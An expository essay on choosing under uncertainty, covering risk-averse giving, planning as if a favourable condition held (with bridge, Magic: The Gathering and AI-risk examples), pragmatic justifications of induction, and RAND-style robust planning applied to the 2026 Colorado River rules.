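Aversion to the worst outcomes favours the long shot. When Clatterbuck applies Buchak's formula with squared probabilities to the total well-being in the world, the advantage of helping shrimp over helping people grows from 60,000 to 150,000.

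*Difference-making risk aversion* has the opposite effect. Clatterbuck applies the same squaring to the improvement over doing nothing, and adds an option to help a million chickens, which have a 0.9 chance of being sentient.

| Option | Chance of helping | Benefit if it helps | Expected benefit | Benefit with squared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
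| Chickens | 0.9 | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 |
| People | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

People now come ahead of shrimp, and would at any chance of shrimp sentience below 0.2. Chickens come first either way. (Clatterbuck's table has 810,000 for chickens in the last column, but the formula gives 1,620,000. The ranking is the same with either figure.) The result for shrimp is fragile, because the rough estimates of shrimp sentience from Clatterbuck's own research group average 0.43.

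The third attitude is ambiguity aversion. Clatterbuck does not model it formally, but argues that it favours either helping people or paying for research into sentience. The choice depends on what the donor measures. If the chance of shrimp sentience is between 0.01 and 0.7, helping people has the larger minimum expected improvement, at 40,000 compared with 10,000 for helping shrimp. But helping shrimp has a much higher minimum expected total well-being, because the worst case for a donor who neglects shrimp is that the shrimp are probably suffering.

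Someone who dislikes futility might also spread their money across several projects. If five independent projects each have a 10% chance of helping, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will. But Clatterbuck notes that the sentience of different invertebrates may not be independent. If it depends on a single fact about evolution, five projects could be little more likely to help than one.

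Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that wanting to make the biggest difference conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. In one example, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who always wanted to make the biggest difference would hope for the severe landslide.

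Jon's preference does no harm because he cannot choose the landslide. But adding risk aversion produces preferences that can lead to worse choices, and Clatterbuck reports a set of bets from their paper that show how. In the version below, a fair coin affects how well the world goes, whatever the donor does.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Improvement over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
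| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| Safe gift | 20 | 10 | 10 or 10 |
| Risky gift | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

The safe gift leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, and the risky gift with an even chance of 10 or 22, so the risky gift stochastically dominates. But a donor who squares the probability of making a difference values the safe gift at 10 and the risky one at 5.5, and therefore chooses the worse prospect for the world.

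Greaves and colleagues also show that such donors can collectively defeat their own cause. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe gift that improves the world by 10 and a risky one that improves it by 22 or by nothing, depending on a coin toss. One donor's risky gift works on heads and the other's on tails. Each donor prefers the safe gift, so together they add 20, although the two risky gifts would have added 22 however the coin landed.

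Clatterbuck replies that someone could care, for the world's sake, about how many possible futures are better than they would have been without the gift. The safe gift improves both futures in the table, while the risky gift improves only the tails future. This explains the preference for the safe gift, but the beneficiaries have no obvious reason to share it, because the risky gift gives them the better prospect. Greaves and colleagues accept that people may want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. They deny that this is benevolence, but they don't call it immoral. A donor who maximises the expected improvement, without added caution, avoids both problems.

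*Better difference-making views* tries to repair the attitude instead. One proposal is to sort each option's outcomes before comparing them, so that the worst result of a gift is compared with the worst result of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In the table, the safe gift then improves the world by 10 in both cases and the risky gift by 10 or 12, so the donor correctly chooses the risky gift. Another proposal is to use each option in turn as the baseline, instead of always using inaction. Most versions of this proposal share minimax regret's drawback that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. These versions may also favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does.

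## Planning as if the favourable condition held

A town whose only hope is a flood barrier should build one even if the ground is probably unsound. It could then make every smaller decision, such as how high to build and where to put the gates, as if the ground were certainly sound. This approach gives the right answer less often than it seems to. Planners often defend it by pointing out that if the favourable condition fails, the plan fails whatever they do. It is also attractive when the odds are unknown, because it doesn't require a probability.

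### When the assumption does no harm

The expected utility of an act is the sum of two parts:

V(act) = *p* × V(act, condition holds) + (1 − *p*) × V(act, condition fails)

Suppose the probability *p* that the condition holds is above zero and the same for every act, and that all acts are worth the same if the condition fails. The failure case then adds the same amount to every act's expected value, and each act's value if the condition holds is multiplied by the same *p*. Neither changes how the acts rank, so an agent can find the best one by assuming that the condition holds. The sure-thing principle supports the same step, since under it an agent should ignore states in which its acts all have the same outcome.

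For example, suppose a four-metre barrier is worth 100 on sound ground, a three-metre barrier is worth 80, and both are worthless on unsound ground. If *p* is the probability that the ground is sound, the taller barrier's expected value is higher by 20*p*, so the council should prefer it whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.01. The council can choose the height even if its surveys give conflicting results about the ground.

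The assumption ranks the council's options correctly but gets their values wrong. At *p* = 0.01, the taller barrier has an expected utility of 1. A council that has spent a year planning for sound ground may forget this when it tells residents how safe they are.

Bridge players use the same reasoning. Two partners contract to win a certain number of tricks, or rounds in which each of the four players plays a card. *Going For Broke* (2010) gives the example of a player, South, who is missing the king of trumps. The bidding suggests that one opponent, West, has it, but South can make her contract only if the other opponent, East, does. She therefore plays as if East has the king, while still believing that West probably does. If making the contract is all that matters, she has no reason to work out the odds.

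Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering call this *playing to your outs*, where an *out* is a development that would still let a losing player win. Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, explains that a player who is far behind should work out which draws would still give a chance of winning and plan for one of them, even if it is unlikely, because the tempting alternative of limiting the damage almost always fails. Wizards of the Coast (2015), the game's publisher, illustrates this with a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel and drew a card that deals damage. The obvious play was to destroy Ruel's best creature, but Jones was too far behind for that to save him, so he used the card on Ruel himself.

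Ladish recommends the same attitude to people who think humanity will probably not survive advanced AI, as an alternative to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan "dying with dignity". Most of the debate about outs comes from this proposal, but its main points apply to any long shot.

### Losses that the assumption hides

Most acts differ at least slightly in value when the condition fails, and even a small difference can matter a great deal if failure is likely, for example if the condition has only a 5% chance of holding.

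| | Condition holds (5%) | Condition fails (95%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 60 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Modest plan | 30 | 2 | 3.4 |

Someone who assumes the condition holds will choose the bold plan, 60 against 30, but the modest plan is better. It gives up 30 in the unlikely case that the condition holds and gains 2 in the likely case that it fails. The break-even probability, L / (L + G), is 2/32, or 6.25%, so the assumption would have led to the right choice if the condition had been slightly more likely.

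The bridge player has this problem too, because, as *Going For Broke* points out, it matters in bridge whether a player falls short by one trick or two. Suppose South's contract is four spades, which requires ten tricks. When penalties are at their lowest, making the contract scores 420 points and each missing trick loses 50. Suppose also that playing as if East holds the king makes the contract if East has it but falls two tricks short if West does, while a safer line always falls one short. Compared with the safer line, the bold line gains 470 points when East has the king and loses 50 when West does. South should then choose the bold line only if East has at least a 9.6% chance of holding the king.

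Sometimes a player can succeed whether or not the favourable condition holds. In the newspaper column *Bridge by Frank Stewart*, Stewart (2015) advises players who need the opponents' cards to lie a certain way to assume that they do. But a player whose contract is in danger only if the cards lie a certain way should assume that they lie that way, and take precautions. In his example, South was in four spades and hoped that West had the ace of clubs and East the king of diamonds. Each card was with the other opponent, and South fell one trick short. South could have made the contract whichever opponent had the king by playing the ace of diamonds and then a low diamond. If the cards had lain as South hoped, South's line would have gained only one trick more than the contract required.

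Costs create the same kind of difference, because the planner pays them even if the plan fails. Suppose the four-metre barrier costs the equivalent of 15 and the three-metre barrier costs 5. On sound ground, the taller one is still better, by 85 to 75. On unsound ground, the town loses 15 with the taller barrier and 5 with the shorter one. The taller barrier is now better only if the ground is at least 50% likely to be sound, whereas without the costs it was better at any probability above zero.

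A planner who assumes the condition holds also has no reason to pay for a hedge or a test. If the council assumes the ground is sound, it will see even a perfectly reliable test bore as a waste of money.

### Assumptions that pile up

Suppose the town's plan needs sound ground, a grant from the national government and a type of pump that nobody has built yet. If each has a 30% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Each assumption might look tolerable when the council makes it, but together they leave the council planning for a situation that is very unlikely to arise.

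The more assumptions a plan needs, the smaller its shortfall against a rival plan must be when one of them fails, if it is to remain the better choice. Suppose a bold plan beats a modest one by 30 if all its assumptions hold.

| Assumptions, each with a 0.3 chance | Chance that all hold | Largest loss on failure that still justifies the bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12.9 |
| 2 | 9% | 3.0 |
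| 3 | 2.7% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.07 |

If the bold plan is worse by 2 when it fails, as in the earlier example, it is still the right choice with two of these assumptions but not with three.

Yudkowsky described this habit in 2017 in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. A character called Amber wants to make her company's delivery drones secure, and Coral, a security expert, tells her how unlikely this is. Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral has said is false, since she can't win if it is true, and admits that she reasons this way whenever winning starts to look unlikely. Coral replies that she can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but that doing it more often would soon bring the probability of Amber's "mental world" close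 to zero. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reader recalls Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this "approximately once" without it being a bad idea.

This is sensible as a warning about a habit, but the right number of assumptions depends on how probable they are and how much the plans differ if the assumptions fail. Three independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding, have a 73% chance of all holding. But assumptions may be linked. If the government will pay for the barrier exactly when a reliable survey finds the ground sound, a council that already assumes sound ground adds almost no risk by also assuming the grant.

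Ladish separates "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for any plan to succeed. On this view, a good plan will probably need several unlikely things, and someone can reasonably start work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen in time. The decomposition supports this view. If every plan that could save the town needs the same three conditions, and every plan is worth the same without them, the council can assume all three. But it can't add a fourth just because that would make one particular plan easier.

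### Acts that affect the probability

So far, *p* has been the same for every act. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reproduces a passage in which the American philosopher William James describes a case where it isn't. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap, and has no experience to suggest they can make it. If the climber is confident, the confidence steadies their feet and they may succeed. If they think it would be wrong to act on an untested assumption, they hesitate until exhausted and trembling, then jump in despair.

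If a confident climber has an 80% chance of clearing the gap and a hesitant one has 40%, believing in success is useful because it doubles the chance. James limited this point to facts that depend partly on the believer's own effort, which excludes facts such as the movements of the stars. It also excludes the firmness of a council's ground, which the council's confidence can't change.

Even for the climber, believing that the jump will succeed helps with making it but not with deciding whether to make it. If there were a slow way down with a 90% chance of survival, a climber who felt certain of clearing the gap might jump instead, with only an 80% chance. The climber in James's example can't make this mistake because there is no other way down.

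Few people can choose to be confident, though they can often choose to act as if they were. *Going For Broke* contrasts the bridge player with a woman who joins Alcoholics Anonymous as a last resort. The programme requires her to surrender her life to a higher power she has never believed in. The bridge player can play as if East holds the king while expecting West to have it, but the woman can't surrender to a higher power while doubting that it exists. If a strategy works only for someone who believes in it, the odds alone may not justify adopting it, because the agent must also be able to hold the belief.

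An act can also change *p* by changing the physical conditions. Suppose the ground has a 0.3 chance of being sound, and strengthening it before building would cost the town 10 and raise the chance to 0.6.

| | Ground is sound | Ground is not sound | Chance of sound ground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Raise the houses | 40 | 40 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Strengthen, then build | 90 | −10 | 0.6 | 50 |

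A council that assumes sound ground will compare 100, 40 and 90, and build at once, which is the worst of the three options. The only benefit of strengthening is that it makes sound ground more likely, and the council's assumption leaves this out. Planning as if a condition held therefore discourages efforts to bring it about, even though those efforts may be the most useful thing a planner can do.

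### Other goals

A card player who only wants to win should keep playing as long as some sequence of draws could still win the game. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a game of Magic in which no sequence could. The opponent has eight life points and will win in two turns. The losing player's best draw each turn removes only three points, so winning would take at least three turns. The article advises conceding.

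Conceding can be sensible even when the right card could still win the game, because players have other uses for their time. If winning is worth 100 to a player and a free evening is worth 1, the player should concede once the chance of winning falls below 1%. A player who assumes that the right card will come overlooks this, because on that assumption the game is always worth playing.

A commenter on Ladish's post makes the same objection about more serious matters. A drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chance of survival by 2%, but perhaps not if it improves it by 0.02%. Someone who plays to their outs will take the action in both cases if it is the best out available. The post warns that most "crazy or violent" plans are unlikely to work, but the commenter replies that the best of several very unlikely plans might still be a drastic one. The objection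 seems right, and it applies to any argument for choosing a plan only because it has the best chance of success. That chance also has to be large enough to justify the plan's downsides.

### Outs that nobody has listed

The commenter Joe Collman has a different worry, that people outside games don't know their outs as Magic players do. A player knows which cards are in the deck and what each one does. In ordinary life, something that looks like an out may not be one, and people may have noticed only a small share of the outs that exist. If they play to the ones they can think of, they will feel that they are playing to all their outs, and may ruin other outs without realising it. Collman's example is a plan to gain time whatever the consequences, which can look rational to someone who assumes, perhaps without ever stating it, that nobody else has found or will find another solution.

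Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a planner knows of one way out with a 5% chance of working, and something the planner hasn't thought of has a further 10% chance of rescuing them. A bold plan raises the first chance to 8%, but it makes enemies and uses up reserves, which halves the second to 5%. The planner sees the first chance rise from 5% to 8%, but the total falls from 15% to 13%.

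Another commenter thinks that if one of the outs is that the next few turns go better than expected, a player will usually do better by making generally strong moves than by betting on a particular card. A second compares the situation to programming, where someone who doesn't know where the bugs are should tidy up the code. A third worries that a hundred people playing to different outs would work at cross purposes, a problem a lone card player doesn't have.

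Ladish agrees that outs are very hard to find but doesn't think other approaches avoid this difficulty, since people without "a map to victory" will probably lose. Ladish expects that in most futures where things go well, some people will have found outs and played to them. At the time, Ladish didn't know of any outs and was working on things that one might require. Playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Ladish also thinks discouraged people giving up on making good plans is a bigger problem than bold people making dangerous ones. Another commenter replies that causing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless readers could do more harm than the many readers helped by the advice do good.

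Ladish answers the complaint that outs are hard to find, but doesn't address the harm that planning for a known out can do to unknown ones. The advice is safest when pursuing an out leaves everything else unchanged, as with research that nobody has to use. It is much less safe when pursuing the out uses up reserves or trust that another solution might need. One commenter therefore reads Yudkowsky as preferring work that does no harm if its assumptions are false.

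### Weighting every scenario

The as-if method is useful because effort matters more in some scenarios than in others. Extra effort is wasted if a problem is so easy that it will be solved anyway, or so hard that nothing will solve it, so it makes sense to concentrate on the cases in between. A planner can do this without forgetting how likely those cases are, but it is a mistake to treat them as the only ones.

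*Weighting by impact* means multiplying each scenario's *plausibility* (how likely it is) by its *tractability* (how much extra effort would improve the outcome if that scenario were the true one). The product is how much the scenario should count in the plan.

Suppose the town needs a public vote to pay for its barrier, and measures support on a scale from 0 to 10. Low support is more plausible than high support, and the probability density falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at 10. The chance of winning the vote follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(*x* − 5))), where *x* is the level of support. It rises from almost zero when support is low to one half when support is 5, and to almost one when support is high. The tractability of a level of support is the slope of the curve at that level, or how much the chance of winning rises for each small unit of support that a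 campaign adds.

| Support | Plausibility (density) | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.068 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.224 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.224 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.068 | 0.004 |

Support levels of 3 and 7 are equally tractable, but 3 is more than twice as plausible, so it should count for more than twice as much in planning. A campaigner who looked only at tractability would treat the two as equally important and plan for support of 5. The product of plausibility and tractability peaks at about 4.8, and roughly 59% of the total impact comes from levels below 5, so the campaign should prepare more for a hostile public than for a friendly one.

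The calculation also shows how much the as-if method exaggerates the value of added support. Nearly two thirds of the available impact comes from support between 4 and 6, but there is only a 20% chance that support is in that range. If support were exactly 5, a small increase would raise the chance of winning at a rate of 37.5 percentage points per unit. Averaged over all levels of support, the rate is only 10 points per unit. A campaign that cost the equivalent of 20 points per unit would look worthwhile to someone who assumed support of 5, but it would cost more than it was worth.

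Continuing to consider the other scenarios also makes it easier to change course. Suppose a planner has put all their effort into a scenario with a 5% chance because it was the only one where effort seemed to help. If someone then finds a way to make equal progress in a scenario with a 10% chance, the planner should switch, since the same effort would do twice as much good. A planner who had stopped thinking about the second scenario might miss this opportunity.

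This method handles most of the problems above, provided the planner also counts costs and side effects and lets *p* vary between acts where it should. But it can't give weight to a scenario nobody has thought of. It also requires probabilities, and planners liked the as-if method because it seemed to do without them.

### If anything works, this will

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify *induction*, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, without estimating its odds of success. David Hume had argued that logic can't prove induction reliable, and that pointing to its past success assumes what is in question. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepts both points but denies that a justification has to show that induction will succeed. He describes a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but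 says that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation." Reichenbach concludes that this is enough to justify operating.

The decomposition shows that the physician is assuming the patient will die just as soon without the operation as after a failed one. If so, the patient can decide without knowing the odds of success. Suppose instead that the patient would live for another year without surgery, and that the operation gives ten years if it succeeds and kills them at once if it fails. A patient who values each year equally should then have the operation only if its chance of success is above 10%, even though it is still the only possible cure.

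Reichenbach applies the argument to long-run frequencies. Someone using induction observes how often an event has happened so far, predicts that it will keep happening about as often, and corrects the figure as more cases come in. If the frequency has a limit, then by definition the observed figure will eventually come within any chosen distance of it and stay there. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach therefore calls induction "the best wager we can lay", even though nobody knows whether the world is orderly enough for it to succeed.

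*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) includes a table of the argument that comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

| | World is uniform | World is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Success | Failure |
| Use another method | Success or failure | Failure |

Induction does at least as well as the alternative in both columns, so an agent can choose it without knowing how likely each column is. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach’s Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, restates the argument formally using the dominance principle and the minimax principle, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Both rows of this table have the same worst outcome, so the choice between them depends on dominance.

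Reichenbach's argument avoids one of the bridge player's problems. *Going For Broke* observes that induction has no equivalent of falling two tricks short instead of one. If the world is unpredictable, all methods of prediction fail equally.

Reichenbach admits that many methods besides plain induction find the same limit, because someone can add any correction to the observed frequency as long as the correction shrinks to zero. For example, a person could predict a frequency of 90% for the first million cases, whatever happened, and follow the observed frequency after that. This person would reach the limit too, but probably not in their lifetime. Reichenbach prefers plain induction because it carries the smallest risk. He says the choice matters little since all these methods agree in the end, but that doesn't help someone who needs a prediction this year, when the methods may still disagree.

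Salmon found a more serious problem in the bottom right-hand cell. An oracle might foresee events in a world with no regularities that induction could pick up. Another method would then succeed where induction fails, so induction would no longer dominate, and the choice would depend on how likely such oracles are. Reichenbach answered that people could use induction to check the oracle's record and start following the oracle if its predictions kept coming true. Bakshi notes that Reichenbach gave no argument that this strategy would work.

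### Following whichever method has done best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz used results from machine learning to develop *meta-induction*, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. In each round, each of several methods predicts a number between 0 and 1 and gets a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy. The meta-inductivist uses the methods' predictions and past scores to make its own prediction.

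Simply copying whichever method has the best record can go badly wrong. Suppose two methods predict a series of yes-or-no events, and whichever one the meta-inductivist copies is wrong that time while the other is right. Each method is right half the time, but the person copying them is always wrong. Schurz's solution is to predict a weighted average, with weights that rise steeply as a method's total score grows. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, the gap between the average score of the best method and that of the meta-inductivist is never more than

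1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*)

This gap is the *regret*. With ten methods, it is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000, and it continues to shrink towards zero. The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even if some methods are designed to deceive the meta-inductivist. If an oracle exists and its predictions are available, the meta-inductivist will soon do almost as well as the oracle. This repairs Reichenbach's argument without assigning any probability to the world being orderly.

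The proof assumes that the meta-inductivist can see the other methods' predictions and records, so it doesn't cover a secret oracle. It also assumes that errors are scored so that the average of several predictions never has a larger error than the average of their errors. Meta-induction can only be about as good as the best available method, so if every available method is bad, it will be bad too.

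The proof supports following whichever method has the best record. To get from there to ordinary induction, Schurz observes that inductive methods have so far done better than others in many fields and significantly worse in none. Bakshi raises two problems. People need a way to tell which methods count as inductive before they can compare records, and countless methods have exactly the same record as induction but will disagree with it later. For example, a method could follow the observed frequencies until 2040 and then predict the opposite. Its record today supports it as well as induction's record supports induction. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* concludes that Schurz's argument makes substantial progress but can at best justify following induction for now, and that it needs a strong factual assumption about how successful science has been.

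Following induction "for now" is enough for someone who makes predictions every day and can change methods when one starts to fail, but a town with one barrier to build doesn't have that chance. When *n* is 1 and there are at least two methods, the theorem's limit on regret is above 1. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A council could use the theorem to decide which of its surveyors to trust after several hundred reports on other sites, but it would still need a probability that its own ground is sound.

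## Finding out how much good fortune a plan needs

A council that can't settle on a probability can still work out how good the ground has to be for the barrier to hold. This calculation can show that one plan depends on much more luck than another. The three main methods for it are assumption-based planning, robust decision making and info-gap theory.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around 1990, when the collapse of the Soviet bloc made it unsafe to plan for a single most likely future. The method has five steps and starts from an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies the plan, whether or not the planners know they are making it.

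1. List the plan's assumptions and pick out the *load-bearing* ones, whose failure would force a large change in the plan.
2. Find which of these are *vulnerable*, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are events that would clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
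5. Choose hedges, which limit the loss if it fails anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the difference between the last two steps with an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. The output for the town's barrier might look like this.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
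| The ground is sound | The first section sinks as it goes up | Strengthen the ground | Raise the lowest houses |
| The national government pays half | The draft budget leaves out the grant | Lobby the minister | Design a barrier that the town can build in stages |
| No flood rises above four metres | Records fall at towns upstream | Restore marshes that hold back water | Plan an evacuation |

The first step, identifying a plan's assumptions, is hard because planners rarely write them down. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for the choices in a plan and asking what the world would have to be like for each one to be right. When they applied this to a draft Army doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of which the draft had never stated. One of the eight was that American long-range weapons would work, which was load-bearing because the doctrine would be in serious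 trouble if they didn't. The stated assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies was not load-bearing, since the Army would operate in much the same way alone.

To find vulnerable assumptions, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's purpose. The questions showed which changes the experts considered both possible and important, such as the United Nations gaining an effective army. The team matched these changes to the assumptions they would break and kept four pairs for the next step.

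Some signposts are clearer than others. A rival's public demonstration of a new weapon is hard to misread, but one UN peacekeeping mission does not show that the UN is replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues retell how the oil company Shell used signposts when considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform would pay only if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on European countries continuing to limit imports of Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore worked out which Soviet politicians and economists might lead an opening to the West, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list.

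The method's main weakness is that planners can't know when their list of assumptions is complete, as Dewar and colleagues admit. Long lists also need to be shortened, and the suggested way is to drop the assumptions with the lowest product of importance and probability of failure. This requires the probabilities that planners lacked in the first place, and it can remove the assumption that matters most. Dewar and colleagues note that a planner shortening a list a few years earlier might well have dropped the assumption that the Soviet threat in Europe would last.

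The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two hidden load-bearing assumptions, and describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed continued economic growth shortly before the market fell. These cases show that the method can find assumptions that planners have missed, but not that organisations using it do better, because nobody ran a rival plan for comparison.

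### Robust decision making

The council can use assumption-based planning to learn that its barrier needs sound ground, but not how sound the ground must be. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computer simulation to find such thresholds. Analysts begin with several candidate plans, a model of how each would perform, and a standard for success. They simulate every plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. They then revise the plans to cope with those conditions and run the simulations again. This produces a set of improved plans, each with a description of the circumstances in which it fails.

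The United States used this approach in 2026 to set new rules for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The existing rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were about to expire after a quarter of a century of drought. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) attributes weak protection against the drought partly to earlier probabilistic forecasts that failed to convey the real risks. Audubon (2026) and other conservation groups praised the draft study for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover, the favourable condition on which older plans had relied.

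The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures for each set of rules. They then defined success for each thing the river affects. For Lake Powell, for instance, success meant never falling below 3,500 feet above sea level, because its dam can't generate electricity below 3,490. They used a machine-learning algorithm to find the measure of river flow that best predicted failure and the value at which failure became likely. The algorithm set this value so that about 90% of the futures it classed as safe really were safe.

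The table shows the results for Lake Powell in the final study. Flows are in millions of acre-feet a year, where an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. They are estimates of how much water would pass a point just below the dam if nobody upstream used any.

| Rules | Ten-year average flow at or below which Lake Powell is likely to fall too low | Futures in which it never does, 2027–2039 | Largest planned cut in deliveries |
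|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 19.6 | 4% | 0.6 |
| Supply Driven | 12.5 | 35% | 2.1 |
| Basic Coordination | 11.9 | 19% | 1.48 |
| Preferred (as modelled) | 10.1 | 58% | 3.6 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 9.3 | 81% | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 8.1 | 94% | 4.0 |

The flow averaged 12.1 from 2016 to 2025. The Supply Driven rules would therefore probably fail if the next ten years were like the last ten, so choosing them means relying on a wetter river. The Preferred rules would fail only in a decade about 15% drier than the driest on record, which averaged 11.8. This margin is shrinking, since the Bureau expects the ten years to 2026 to average about 11.5, a new record low.

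The rules that best protect Lake Powell also allow the largest cuts in water for farms and cities downstream. Even under the three most protective sets of rules, Lake Mead falls below its own safety level in about half of all months if the flow averages less than 10.

The seven states that share the Colorado River did not reach a long-term agreement. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework on 21 August, with detailed rules for only the first two years. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's proposal, the government will normally write new rules every two years, within fixed limits, so it can respond to a drier river without having to predict one now.

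The percentages in the table are not probabilities. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), analysts built the set of 400 sequences from five sources, including recent records, climate models and a reconstruction of a sixteenth-century drought. They chose half of the sequences to be as different from the others as possible, so that the set would cover a wide range of conditions. Before choosing the last 150, they removed 996 very wet sequences from the 5,600 candidates because they doubted that such high flows were realistic. Their doubt may well be justified, but keeping more wet sequences would have made every set of rules look safer.

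The flow thresholds depend less on this choice, because a council or a state can compare them with whatever river flow it expects. But adding wet futures, in which almost any rules succeed, can still lower the threshold by making 90% accuracy easier to reach. The two measures also rank some rules differently. Basic Coordination survives a slightly drier decade than Supply Driven, but succeeds in far fewer futures. The periods differ by three years, and an average flow can't fully capture the timing of a drought.

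The standard for success matters as much as the choice of futures. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2024) found in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, an earlier study of the same river, that choosing rules for Lake Mead by one preset measure of robustness led to unexpected, severe shortages. To address this, they let people compare several measures and change their requirements after seeing the tradeoffs.

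Researchers have also applied the method to technology policy, where plans often depend on a new technology improving in time. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes an analysis to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) uses work on deep uncertainty to develop proposals for AI policy, such as acting on several parts of a problem at once. Pilditch also warns organisations against handing hard planning problems to language models, partly because deep uncertainty limits how accurate any forecast can be. Language models have improved greatly since then, but this limit applies however capable the planner is.

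### Info-gap theory

When running thousands of simulations is impractical, planners can use info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for cases where they have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it might be. The inputs are a model of each plan's results, the estimate, a result the planner must have and, optionally, a better result the planner would like.

Suppose two flood schemes depend on a new type of pump. Let *x* be the pump's capacity, where 1 is the engineers' best estimate. An ambitious scheme yields 100*x* − 60 and a modest one yields 40*x* − 10. If the estimate is right, the ambitious scheme yields 40 and the modest one 30.

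A scheme's *robustness* is the largest error in the estimate at which the scheme is still sure to deliver the required result. Its *opportuneness* is the smallest error at which the scheme could deliver a specified windfall. If U(α) is the set of all values of *x* within a fraction α of the estimate, then

robustness = the largest α for which the worst result in U(α) is at least the required result

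opportuneness = the smallest α for which the best result in U(α) is at least the windfall

High robustness is good, and so is a low opportuneness figure, which means that a little luck is enough. If the town needs a result of 20, the ambitious scheme works as long as *x* is at least 0.8, so it can tolerate an error of 20%. The modest scheme works down to 0.75, an error of 25%.

| | Result if the estimate is right | Error tolerated if the town needs 20 | Error tolerated if the town needs 30 | Error needed for a windfall of 60 |
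|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious scheme | 40 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Modest scheme | 30 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

If the town needs 30, the order reverses. The modest scheme delivers 30 only if the pump is at least as good as the engineers think, while the ambitious scheme still delivers 30 if the pump is 10% worse than that. The two are equally robust when the town needs about 23.3. So a scheme that looks cautious can depend on more luck than a bold one if the town's requirement is high enough. The table also shows that a plan has no margin for error when it promises exactly what the best estimate predicts.

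*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies the method to a chemical spill above an aquifer, based on a real site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The decision is how much of the contaminated soil to remove, given that removal is expensive and exposes workers to risk. The unknown is how fast the remaining contaminant will reach the water, which depends partly on future rain and snowmelt. Because one storm could wash down a large amount at once, the set U(α) includes a single large surge as well as many small ones, as long as the total squared deviation from the estimate stays within a limit determined by α.

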